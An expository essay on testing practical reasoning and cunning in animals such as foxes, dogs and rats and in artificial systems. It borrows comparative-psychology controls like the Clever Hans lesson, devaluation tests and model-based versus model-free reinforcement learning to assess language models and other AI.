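# Animal-like practical reasoning and cunning in artificial systems, and how they are tested

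## Practical reasoning, cunning and what is known of foxes

Practical reasoning is working out what to do from what one wants and believes. People often do it in words. Animals have no words, but much of their behaviour looks like the product of something similar. To find out whether it is, comparative psychologists, who study learning and behaviour across species, have spent about a century devising tests of whether animals pursue goals, plan, solve physical problems, deceive rivals and adapt when their circumstances change. AI researchers have since put artificial systems through versions of the same tests, so we can ask which of these capacities a system has shown, and what still separates such systems from a mind like a fox's.

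The red fox is a useful standard for the comparison. It has no language, so it does any reasoning without sentences. It lives by catching animals that flee or hide, and it buries food it does not eat immediately. Storing food helps a fox only if it gets back to the food before another animal does. On Bylot Island in the Canadian Arctic, Careau et al. (2007) recorded ravens raiding the food stores of arctic foxes, the first report of its kind, and suggested that the foxes may defend their stores. Foxes also compete with each other. In British cities where foxes are numerous, they live in groups of up to ten adults, with one dominant pair and a varying number of subordinates, according to *Are British urban foxes (Vulpes vulpes) “bold”?*.

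Cunning is narrower than practical reasoning. It means reaching a goal indirectly, by exploiting how another agent or the situation will respond, as when a predator lures a bird instead of chasing it. The philosopher Mark Rowlands, in *Animals Are More Rational Than You Think*, describes how the American alligator sometimes floats with twigs on its snout and seizes birds that come for nest material. Alligators do this only in the nesting season, which he takes as a sign that they have at least some grasp of the seasons and of what birds do in them. But an inherited routine that switches on in spring would produce the same behaviour, so a cunning act does not show how much reasoning produced it.

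### Chrysippus's dog

Philosophers have argued about that gap since antiquity, often using a story that goes back to the Stoic Chrysippus. A dog tracking a rabbit comes to a fork with three paths. It sniffs the first two, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. A scent on the third path would explain the choice, but the dog never checked for one, so it seems to have reasoned by elimination: the rabbit went by A, B or C; not A; not B; therefore C. Logicians call the two-option form of this inference a disjunctive syllogism.

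There are simpler explanations. A dog that has chased many rabbits may have learned that when two openings have no scent, running through the last one leads to the rabbit. Associative learning (the strengthening or weakening of links between situations, actions and rewards) would account for this. Or the dog may keep something like a map of the places where the rabbit could be, cross off each one its nose rules out, and run to the one that is left. This second process should count as thinking about where the rabbit is, but it doesn't require the concepts "or" and "not", and it is somewhere between a reflex and an argument.

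Experimenters have turned the story into a test with two cups. The experimenter shows the animal that both cups are empty, puts food in one of them behind a barrier, then shows the animal that cup A is still empty and lets it choose. Rowlands reports that great apes, monkeys, ravens and dogs have all succeeded by picking cup B. But an animal that merely avoids a cup it has seen to be empty will also pick B. It would help to use four cups, arranged in two pairs with one piece of food in each pair, and reveal one empty cup. An animal that reasons by elimination should choose the other cup in that pair, which must contain food. An animal that only avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer that cup's partner to the two cups in the other pair.

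José Luis Bermúdez, another philosopher, doubts on principle that any animal could reason this way. He argues that grasping "if A then B" means grasping that two thoughts are related in a certain way, and that animals cannot think about thoughts. Rowlands answers that the animal only needs to think that the food is in one of two cups and that it is not in this one, which requires no thoughts about thoughts. Children make such inferences long before anyone teaches them what a proposition is. Rowlands's reply seems right, but it removes only an objection in principle. Experiments are still needed to tell whether a given animal works out where the food is by elimination or merely avoids the empty cup.

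Dogs typically pass these tests only when the experimenter moves the cups remotely. With a person in the room, they watch the person's face instead of the cups. Failure on a test can therefore reflect what an animal attends to or fears, rather than how well it reasons. The same difficulty comes up with foxes.

### Reasons tied to contexts, and knowing how

In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without full conceptual ability, which she defines as the power to take information apart, recombine the parts and draw inferences from them in any context. Such an animal can occupy "islands of practical rationality", acting for reasons in certain contexts but unable to carry those reasons over to others. Much of the argument over the dog leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that an animal either reasons as people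 do or merely reacts.

Practical reasoning requires that an animal can pursue one goal by different means, use the same means for different goals, and try again when an attempt fails. Psychologists test for part of this by changing the value of a reward after training. It also requires that the animal can make mistakes, so that there is a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another. Hurley's example is a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C. It has never seen A and C together, but it registers that A outranks C and uses this in pursuing various goals. The same monkey might be unable to infer from tree A having more fruit than tree B, and tree B more than tree C, that tree A has more than tree C. Hurley offers this only as a possibility.

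Thermostats are an awkward case for Hurley because they too vary their output to reach a target, yet nobody thinks they have reasons. She answers that a thermostat can't get its task wrong, as opposed to simply pursuing a different target. On her account, an agent needs more complex control, for instance a "forward model" that predicts the results of an act before feedback arrives and can run through alternatives offline. It also needs a setting, such as an evolutionary history, that gives it something it is supposed to do. She is inclined to think that the two together suffice, but admits that she has no knockdown argument. Some artificial systems have the forward model, but her argument does not settle whether training gives a program a function in the way that natural selection gives one to an animal.

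If reasons can be local, as Hurley holds, then success on one test task is weak evidence of success on the next, and a fox that is clever about buried food may fail with a latch. People also reason unevenly. Some psychologists claim that people spot a broken rule much more reliably when breaking it amounts to cheating on a social contract. Hurley replies that people have the general ability but do not always use it, and she cites their use of language as evidence, which is of a kind we lack for foxes.

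A second dispute concerns skill. A fox that catches voles knows how to do something, and philosophers disagree about whether knowing how is a kind of knowing facts. Intellectualists think it is. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* quotes one of them, Jason Stanley, who holds that a person knows how to ride a bicycle or cook a meal solely by knowing facts about those activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the classical arguments on both sides. One argument against intellectualism is that it leads to a regress. If every intelligent act required consulting a fact first, then consulting that fact, which can also be done well or badly, would require another consultation, and so on without end. Someone can also know every fact in a swimming manual and still be unable to swim. And one hunter can know how to hunt better than another, while knowledge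 of a fact does not seem to come in degrees. In favour of intellectualism, "knows how to" behaves grammatically like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which do ascribe knowledge of facts. Acting intentionally also seems to involve knowing something about how one will bring the result about.

In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) objected that a well-known defence of intellectualism by Stanley and Timothy Williamson gave no reason to take the view seriously. If all know-how is factual knowledge, as intellectualists hold, and factual knowledge is fairly sophisticated, then either foxes have more of it than we would expect or they do not know how to hunt. Robertson and Springle (2026), in *Dumb like a fox?*, examine three ways an intellectualist might deal with this problem and reject all three. They argue that the opposing view accounts better for what look like skilful acts in animals.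 An intellectualist can escape the regress by no longer requiring that one consult the fact before acting, but it is then hard to say what the fox's factual knowledge consists in, apart from its skill. Language models raise the opposite problem, since they can state many facts about catching voles without ever having caught one.

### What researchers have measured in foxes

The evidence for memory in foxes comes from their hoarding. When David Macdonald published *Food caching by red foxes and some other carnivores* (1976), nobody knew how much use a fox that buried food, or any other fox, could make of the store. He watched wild foxes through infra-red binoculars, some of them radio-tagged, and ran experiments with hand-reared tame foxes, which he walked on a long leash or let run free with a radio tag. The foxes could find their stores again. According to Wildlife Online's *Red Fox Diet*,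 his vixen recovered about 90% of the food she had buried herself. She found only about 20% of the extra mice that Macdonald buried within three metres of her stores, and a quarter of her own food when he dug it up and moved it one metre. She seems to have remembered the exact spots, because a fox that went to roughly the right area and then searched by smell should have found most of the planted and moved food.

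The design is neat, but the percentages come from a single animal. Fifteen years later, Jacobs (1991) wrote in introducing experiments on grey squirrels that there was still only limited evidence that any mammal remembers where it has stored food, and cited Macdonald's work for that evidence.

Remembering a place also doesn't show that a fox is planning for hunger. Fox cubs begin to bury food at about six weeks, and Wildlife Online describes a hand-reared vixen who, without being taught, hid a packet of chocolate biscuits under a stair carpet, two to a stair. J. David Henry, who studied foxes in the Canadian boreal forest, compared scattering food over many small holes with keeping it all in one larder. Wildlife Online's *Are there exceptions to the “foxes scatter cache rule* reports his results as nearly equal average losses, with a standard deviation of 4.39 for larders and 1.67 for scattered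 stores. Scattering therefore does little to reduce the average loss but makes losses much more predictable. A fox can follow this sound policy without having worked out why it helps, because selection may have favoured the behaviour.

Foxes seldom return to a store they have emptied, and another of Henry's ideas explains this without assuming that they remember each one. Henry (1977), in *The Use of Urine Marking in the Scavenging Behavior*, noted that biologists had seldom run well-controlled experiments on free-living mammals, and examined the urine that foxes leave as they scavenge. By his account, a fox urinates on a hole it has emptied, and any fox that later smells the urine can tell that digging there is a waste of time. In some cases foxes dug anyway, presumably because the smell of food was too strong.

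The best evidence on problem-solving comes from Morton, Gartner and colleagues (2023), in *Urban foxes are bolder but not more innovative than their rural conspecifics*. They left home-made puzzle feeders at 200 places in Scotland and England, one feeder to a place, for about two weeks each, with a motion-triggered camera nearby. There were eight designs, and none asked for much: a fox had to lift a hinged box, push through a sheet of aluminium, or pull a stick out of a pipe so that food came with it. Foxes appeared at 104 places. Their reactions then thinned out quickly:

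| What foxes did | Number of places |
|---|---|
| Appeared on camera | 104 |
| Visibly noticed the feeder | 96 |
| Touched it | 31 |
| Got the food out | 12 |

Foxes in more urban places were more likely to touch the feeder, but among places where a fox touched it, urban surroundings made no significant difference to whether the fox got the food. That second comparison covers only about thirty places, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Morton and colleagues could not tell individual foxes apart, and they measured innovation only by whether a fox got the food out. To check whether the foxes disliked the food, they returned to 30 of the places and left it on open ground with no feeder. Seventeen foxes reached it before other animals did, and all 17 ate it. Something about the feeder put them off, perhaps fear of new things. At most of the places the foxes never attempted the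 puzzle, so the study does not show whether they could have solved it.

Over 45 years, breeders in Siberia selected one population of foxes for approaching people without fear or aggression. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes a study in which Brian Hare and his colleagues tested whether kits from this population could use human gestures. The kits did so as skilfully as dog puppies, and better than kits from a second population that had not been bred for tameness. Neither population had been bred for reading gestures. One explanation is that selection removed the fear or lack of interest that had kept the foxes from using a social skill they already had with humans. If that is right, ordinary foxes may have the skill too, and a standard test would miss it.

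BBC Newsround states as fact that foxes use the Earth's magnetic field to hunt. The claim goes back to observations that Jaroslav Červený and colleagues published in 2011 on the compass direction in which foxes leap at hidden prey. The foxes' preferred direction is a correlation, and a magnetic sense is one possible explanation for it. Even if that explanation is correct, it concerns how foxes perceive their prey and isn't evidence about how they reason.

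The fox's reputation rests mostly on other material, such as anecdotes. *Rapid Urbanization of Red Foxes in Estonia* lists five reports from the public of foxes that watched the traffic and crossed the road at safe moments. Wildlife Online passes on an allotment keeper's account of a subordinate fox that carefully buried a prized sausage, then badly buried a smelly scrap of fish a foot away. The dominant fox that regularly robbed him dug up the scrap and left. Her account may be accurate, and the scrap may have been a deliberate decoy as she believes, but one incident cannot rule out luck or a fox that buries things unevenly. Morton and colleagues note that household surveys, diet studies and direct observation mostly find even bin-raiding uncommon, and they suspect that a few well-publicised foxes account for the belief that it is common.

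Controlled studies of red foxes cover memory for places, willingness to handle strange objects, use of human gestures and possibly a compass sense. They include no cup test of reasoning by elimination, and the reports of false alarm calls concern deception in a different species, the arctic fox. The animal evidence for most of the capacities that make up practical reasoning comes from rats, apes and crows. The fox serves here as an example of an animal whose way of life seems to require all of these capacities together.

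### The kinds of artificial system

Artificial systems differ from one another as much as animals do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, advise profiling them across seven capacities rather than ranking them on a single scale of agency. The capacities are representing the world, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning, learning from error, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and a sponge larva both rate low on this profile.

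Four terms cover most of the systems that researchers have tested. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program trained by trial and error to collect reward in an environment, such as a game or a simulated room. One example is AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will follow from an action, and an agent that has one can compare several actions before trying any of them. A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, receiving observations and issuing actions. The software that supplies the model's observations, memory and tools is called the harness, and the same model can score very differently in different harnesses. A learned robot controller turns camera images and readings from a robot's joints into movements, and has to do so in real time. Chai and Railton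 point out that people still set the goals for most such systems and leave the program to find the sub-goals and the plan. Animals also form and revise their final goals.

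## How a capacity is inferred from behaviour

Very different processes can produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer a capacity from behaviour in both animals and machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and eat them once the shells crack. The crows may have learned that cars work as nutcrackers, or they may be dropping nuts from a height as their ancestors did long before there were cars. Watching crows drop more nuts won't show which explanation is right. A researcher has to find a case where the two explanations predict different things, such as whether crows drop more nuts when a car is coming, and hold constant other factors that could matter, such as the season and the distance to the nearest nut tree.

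Statistics solve only part of this problem. Suppose an animal chooses among four cups twelve times and finds the food seven times. If it were guessing, the probability of exactly k correct choices would be C(12,k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(12−k), where C(12,k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of twelve. It would average three correct choices, and adding up the values for k = 7 to k = 12 shows that it would get seven or more right only about 1.4% of the time, so most researchers would rule out guessing. But suppose the experimenter unwittingly never hides food under the two end cups, and the animal has learned to ignore them and guesses between the other two. It would then get seven or more right about 39% of the time without any idea where the food was on a given trial. It might also have smelled the food or followed the experimenter's eyes. The result is evidence against guessing among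 all four cups, but it gives no reason to prefer memory or reasoning to these other explanations.

The figure also applies only to one animal making one attempt. If ten animals all guess, the chance that at least one scores seven or more is about 13%. This matters because successes are easier to publish. *Understanding the limits to animal cognition* (2024) describes a bias in the field towards positive and exciting results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey of 210 researchers in which the median respondent had published, or expected to publish, 80% of their studies. Of those surveyed, 29 mentioned negative or uninteresting results as a reason for leaving work unpublished.

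### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early twentieth century, seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Some observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and a board that studied him in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans by varying what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Questioners made these changes unknowingly, and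 Pfungst could not suppress his own when he tried. Sending the trainer away had been a sensible control, but it ruled out only one of the people who could have been cueing Hans.

In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed that when several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, psychologists should favour the one that appeals to "lower" rather than "higher" faculties. This rule, known as Morgan's canon, would have been good advice about Hans, although it isn't obvious that reading a stranger's involuntary expressions is a lower faculty than counting to five. Critics of the canon object more generally that it is unclear which faculties are lower, since people have used the word to mean sensory, associative, unconscious or merely simple.

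If "lower" means simple, anyone defending the canon must give a reason to think that simpler explanations of behaviour are more often true, and must specify which kind of simplicity counts. Some researchers explain how chimpanzees act around rivals with a list of learned rules about behaviour. Each rule is simple, but nearly every experiment requires a new one, whereas the hypothesis that chimpanzees understand what others can see explains the results with one idea. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, add that researchers tend to treat mathematical models, such as those of associative learning, as simpler than the alternatives merely because they are mathematical.

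Morgan defended his canon on evolutionary grounds rather than on simplicity, arguing that higher faculties evolve from lower ones and so should be rarer. In a modern version of the argument, associative learning is widespread among animals and is therefore a likely explanation for any one animal's behaviour. Some researchers have applied this argument even to ravens that appear to plan. But the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich points out that if researchers credit associative learning whenever it fits the data, it will look widespread partly for that reason. The argument also does little to justify applying the canon to machines, which did not inherit their abilities from a common ancestor. A sceptic about a language model needs different grounds, such as the ability of these models to memorise text.

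The most serious objection to Morgan's canon is that researchers who always choose the lower explanation will more often deny abilities that animals have, even though they will less often credit animals with abilities they lack. Whether the canon is a good rule therefore depends on the consequences of each mistake. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that when a finding bears on animal welfare, researchers should adjust their standard of evidence to how morally serious it would be to be wrong.

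### Dogs and the hidden treat

Tests of dogs show how researchers can wrongly conclude that an animal lacks a capacity. In the invisible displacement task, an experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that can work out what happened should look behind the screen. Dogs do poorly at this, and early researchers concluded that they lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) blame the task, because the container distracts dogs and they follow it instead of the treat. They cite a 2014 study by Corsin Müller and colleagues, who found that moving an object with a device lowered dogs' scores even when the move was visible. Later studies that used several independent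 measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

The early conclusion was therefore unjustified, but it is still unclear how much dogs can do. A dog may know that a hidden treat still exists but be unable to infer where someone has moved it. In a related task, the experimenter hides a reward under one of two cups and then swaps the cups. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) lists dogs among the species that either fail this task or may pass it by association.

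One remedy for ambiguous failures is a baseline test, an easier task with the same set-up that the animal should pass if it understands the situation. New Caledonian crows at first did badly on a task in which they watched a person move food from the place where they had been finding it to a new one. After researchers trained them to follow human hands, they did about as well as great apes. Their first failure would usually be interpreted as an inability to stop themselves from searching the old place, but failure after the training would have been much better evidence of poor self-control.

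### Controls for other explanations

Animals can learn the right answer during a test if each correct choice brings a reward. Researchers therefore look at the first trial, before the animal has received any reward. African grey parrots will pass tokens through a window to a partner who can exchange them for food. Most of the parrots did this on their first trial, whereas parrots that were learning during the test would be expected to start slowly and improve. Researchers can also give rewards that don't depend on the right answer. New Caledonian crows that had learned to use a tool of a certain size in a vending machine went on to make tools of that size from paper, although the experimenters rewarded half of all the tools they made, whatever the size. Neither method rules out behaviour that the animal inherited or had learned before the test. Each animal also has only one first trial, and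 an animal guessing among four cups has a one in four chance of being right.

Changing the materials tests whether the animal learned a general rule or only the particular items. Experimenters trained pigeons to put pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order, then gave them pictures of up to nine shapes. The pigeons could order those too. Mitchell and Martha Lewis used the same idea on language models. In a letter puzzle, abc changes to abd and the solver must change pqrs in the same way. They supplied an alphabet with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People solved these puzzles about as well as those using the normal alphabet, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about current systems.

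Pfungst removed a cue when he hid the questioner's face, and experimenters do the same when they move the cups in a dog's reasoning test by remote control. A variant leaves the cue in place but removes the reason to respond to it. In the trap-tube task, an animal must use a tool to get food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Turning the tube upside down makes the trap harmless, but an animal that has only learned to move food away from the trap should still avoid it. Apes passed this control once the experimenters let them pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away, which suggests that having to push had hidden some of what they understood.

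A more general method is to find a situation in which rival explanations predict different mistakes. For example, one jar might hold 40 good tokens, which earn food, and 20 bad ones, which don't, while another holds 5 good and 10 bad. A person draws one token from each jar, hidden in a closed fist, and the animal chooses a fist. An animal that compares proportions will choose the draw from the first jar. An animal that avoids the jar with more bad tokens will choose the draw from the second, which is less likely to earn food. In experiments with this logic, capuchin monkeys seem to avoid the larger number of bad tokens, while great apes and kea, a New Zealand parrot, seem to compare proportions. If the jar with more good tokens had always had fewer bad ones, both strategies would have led to the same choices, and the experiments could not have distinguished them.

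The same method works on machines. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a test of a neural network that appears to classify objects as well as people do. When an experimenter rearranges an object's parts so that what was above is now below, people reclassify the object but the network does not. The network appears to have classified objects by their parts alone, which was enough during training.

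Finding the right rival explanation can take years. In 2007 psychologists reported that infants who had watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down almost always reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they changed when the climber bounced, the infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that details of the new version might have kept infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell tells this history because she thinks such exchanges are common in psychology and too rare in AI, where researchers tend to report a score and move on.

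### Signatures

In 2022 Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed making errors the main object of study. They contrast "success testing", which checks whether an animal solves a problem, with "signature testing", which looks for the pattern of errors, limits and biases that a particular mechanism would produce. Pigeons, for example, compare two numbers faster and more accurately when the numbers are far apart. Bastos and Taylor take this as a signature of representing numbers in order on a scale, since a pigeon that had memorised each pair separately should not find close pairs harder. But pictures of eight and nine shapes also look more alike than pictures of two and nine, so experiments testing for this signature still need to control for appearance.

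Researchers studying GPT-4's errors also found a pattern characteristic of language models. GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was a string of text that was probably rare in its training data than on an equivalent task with a more common answer. A person working through the same steps would have little reason to show that pattern, but it fits a system that learned by predicting the next piece of text.

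Signatures do not always show which process produced a behaviour, because two mechanisms can produce the same errors as well as the same successes. Johanni Brea and colleagues, for example, built two computer models of food-storing birds. One recovers a hidden item by replaying the past event, while the other only links places and times with states such as hunger. Both matched the behaviour of real birds in the laboratory. Testing for signatures is still better than counting successes, because each further pattern to be explained rules out some competing hypotheses, though more than one may remain.

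### What is different about machines

A language model's training text may include the questions in a published benchmark, or articles that describe a famous animal experiment and give the correct choice. Even when the exact question is absent, the model may be able to construct an answer from similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. An animal psychologist would have the same worry about a subject that had already practised the task, but usually knows the animal's history. Outsiders often cannot search a large model's training data, so their main protection is to use new items and altered versions of old ones.

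The format in which a model receives a test can hide an ability. Before a language model receives text, software divides it into tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, so a common number such as 100 may arrive as a single unit. This makes long sums harder for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic, and Voudouris and colleagues report that performance rises greatly when researchers reduce this problem. The same concern applies to tests adapted from rodent research.

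An interface can also supply information that the test was meant to leave out. Mitchell's group gave several models ConceptARC puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. The models did badly when they received the grids as images. They sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. They did much better when they received the grids as arrays of numbers, with a number for each colour. But this format let them look for arithmetic patterns in the colour codes, which are arbitrary and not visible to a person looking at the colours. Google's Gemini based one of its rules on such a pattern.

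A researcher can run one model a thousand times and measure precisely how it behaves on a task, but this is more like giving a thousand trials to one animal than testing a thousand animals, because every run has the same training behind it. If the model always gives its most probable answer, asking the same question twelve times amounts to one trial, and the calculation with the four cups no longer applies because it assumes independent trials. Retraining a reinforcement-learning agent from a different random start gives something closer to a new individual. This is usually too expensive for large language models, and models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same text.

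### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from performance, what the system does when a task calls on it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, where it explains why someone who knows English can still say "swimmed" or lose track of a long sentence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people and machines have neglected it. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one at rest, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

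Firestone recommends "species-fair" tests, which account for the different constraints on humans and machines. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can give any answer. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

People could use the distinction to excuse any failure. Firestone's example of a chimpanzee shows how to guard against this. Chimpanzees cannot produce the sounds of English, so their failure to speak it could be merely a limit on performance. Researchers removed that obstacle by raising a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its syntax, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language. Anyone who blames a failure on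 performance should therefore name an obstacle that researchers can remove. If scores rise when they remove it, as they did for the crows that learned to follow hands, the earlier failure was misleading, but if scores stay low, the excuse is much weaker.

Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Mitchell's group asked people and models to state the rule behind each ConceptARC answer. When the grid was right, people gave the rule the puzzle's designer intended about 90% of the time, and models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples through an unintended feature. Mitchell accepts that a stated rule is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though the stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced.

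Critics could call this standard anthropocentric, since it marks a model down for solving a puzzle in a way that people would not. The same charge is familiar in animal research. The philosopher Cameron Buckner says that researchers often compare animals with an inflated picture of human thought, when people also rely on shortcuts and associations. For machines, the charge seems only partly right. Practical reasoning does not have to work as it does in people, so an unfamiliar mechanism does not disqualify a model. But a rule that depends on the numbers assigned to colours will fail when someone changes the numbers, and this is a fault by any standard because the solver was supposed to find a rule about the grids.

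### Bringing animal methods to machines

Voudouris and colleagues conclude that AI researchers should adopt the habits of comparative psychology, controlling for other explanations and allowing for the constraints of the system they test. They base this on what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if the parts are arranged in the right way. Mitchell made a similar case in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. She asked researchers to design controls, vary the test items, examine mechanisms and errors, and value negative results.

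One reply is that controls designed for animals may not fit machines. The first-trial control, for example, guards against learning from rewards during the test, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed during testing, and a new run normally starts with no memory of the last. The model may instead have learned the answer in training, and would then pass the first trial as easily as the hundredth. Concepts may also transfer badly. Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina urge caution in applying rich psychological terms such as "awareness" to AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some artificial systems may call for new concepts.

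This is a good reason not to copy the procedures, but the reasoning behind them still applies. The first-trial control is meant to rule out prior learning of the answer, and a newly written problem does this better for a language model. Baseline tests need less adjustment, since a researcher can check that a model reads a grid correctly before asking it for the rule. With a machine, unlike an animal, a researcher can also erase everything that happened in a run, change one detail and start again, or look inside the system while it works. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes judging models of the brain by both their behaviour and evidence about their internal mechanisms, on the grounds that entirely different computations can produce the same outputs.

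## Goal-directed action and habit

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may trigger pressing because pressing has produced food before. Both processes lead to the same behaviour as long as the lever keeps delivering food that the rat wants. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues devised tests in which the two processes lead to different behaviour.

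*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes Dickinson's two criteria for a goal-directed action. The action must depend on knowledge of what it causes, and on what that outcome is worth at the moment. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response brought reward there before, whatever its outcome is worth now. Experimenters test the first criterion with contingency degradation, in which the reward stays good but the action no longer affects whether it comes. They test the second with outcome devaluation, in which they make the reward worthless after training and see whether the animal stops working for it.

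### The two tests in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether they pressed or not. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had pressed for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, they did this by injecting lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those with an aversion to the food they had pressed for pressed less than the controls.

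The control rats had also developed an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong, so feeling ill in general does not explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test. If it had delivered pellets, a rat could have pressed out of habit, found the pellet disgusting and then pressed less. To press less without getting pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

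Balleine and Dickinson (1998), as described by Griffiths and colleagues, used each rat as its own control. The rats could press a lever or pull a chain, and one action earned sucrose while the other earned food pellets. The rats then ate one of the two foods until they had had enough. When they could choose between lever and chain, again without any reward, they clearly preferred the action that had earned the food they had not just eaten. A general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

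For contingency degradation, Balleine and Dickinson began with the same two actions but then delivered one of the foods free, so that a rat was as likely to get it by doing nothing as by acting. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, give the standard measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

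If a press brings food with probability 0.6 and waiting never does, ΔP is 0.6. If waiting also brings food with probability 0.6, ΔP is 0, although food follows a press as often as before. Pressing should therefore decline little if it is simply strengthened whenever food follows it. The rats reduced the action that no longer changed their chance of getting food, but not the other action.

An animal can pass one test and fail the other, so evidence that an animal or a program meets one of Dickinson's criteria is not evidence that it meets the other. Griffiths and colleagues report that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain, adjust poorly to devaluation but normally to a degraded contingency. Molinero and colleagues cite the reverse pattern in rats with damage to hippocampal structures.

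### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning has two families of methods that correspond closely to habit and goal-directed action. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it after seeing what happens. A common form of the rule is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the resulting situation. Max Q(s′,a′) is the stored value of the best action available in s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the learner expected, and α sets how far one experience shifts the stored value. Because value passes back from each situation to the action that led to it, the rule also offers a possible explanation of conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral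 stimulus that precedes a reward becomes rewarding itself.

A model-based learner stores what tends to follow from each action, P(s′|s,a), and what each result is worth, R(s′). It works out the value of an action when it has to choose:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The sum runs over all the situations the action could lead to. Experience updates the model rather than the values. When action a leads to s′, for instance, the learner can raise P(s′|s,a) by β[1 − P(s′|s,a)], where β has the same role as α, and lower the probabilities of the other results so that the total stays 1. It can revise R(s′) whenever it meets s′, even if it got there some other way.

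Suppose that a lever always delivers food worth 1, that nothing else of value follows, and that the learning rate α is 0.1. After long training, both kinds of learner value pressing at 1. The experimenter then makes the food worthless, away from the lever. The model-based learner multiplies the probability of food, still 1, by the food's new worth, 0, so it values pressing at 0 before it presses again. The model-free learner revises its stored value only after pressing, so that value is still 1. Its first press for the worthless food lowers the value to 0.9, its second lowers it to 0.81, and it takes seven presses to bring the value below 0.5.

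| | Stored value of pressing | Computed value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 |
| Food now worthless, no press yet | 1 | 0 |
| After one press | 0.9 | 0 |
| After seven presses | 0.48 | 0 |

In the rat experiments, no food came during the test, so the reward r was 0 for every animal. A stored value would therefore fall at the same rate whether or not a rat's food was still good. Pressing declines in both groups during such a test, so the decline alone is not evidence of goal-directed action. The evidence is the difference in pressing between the groups, which a purely model-free learner would not show.

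Real rats may have to taste a food again to learn that it has become bad. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a single illness after drinking sucrose did not reduce lever pressing until the rats had tasted sucrose again. In the model's terms, the illness alone had not changed R(s′). But Robert Rescorla found that rats responded less after one illness even without tasting the food again.

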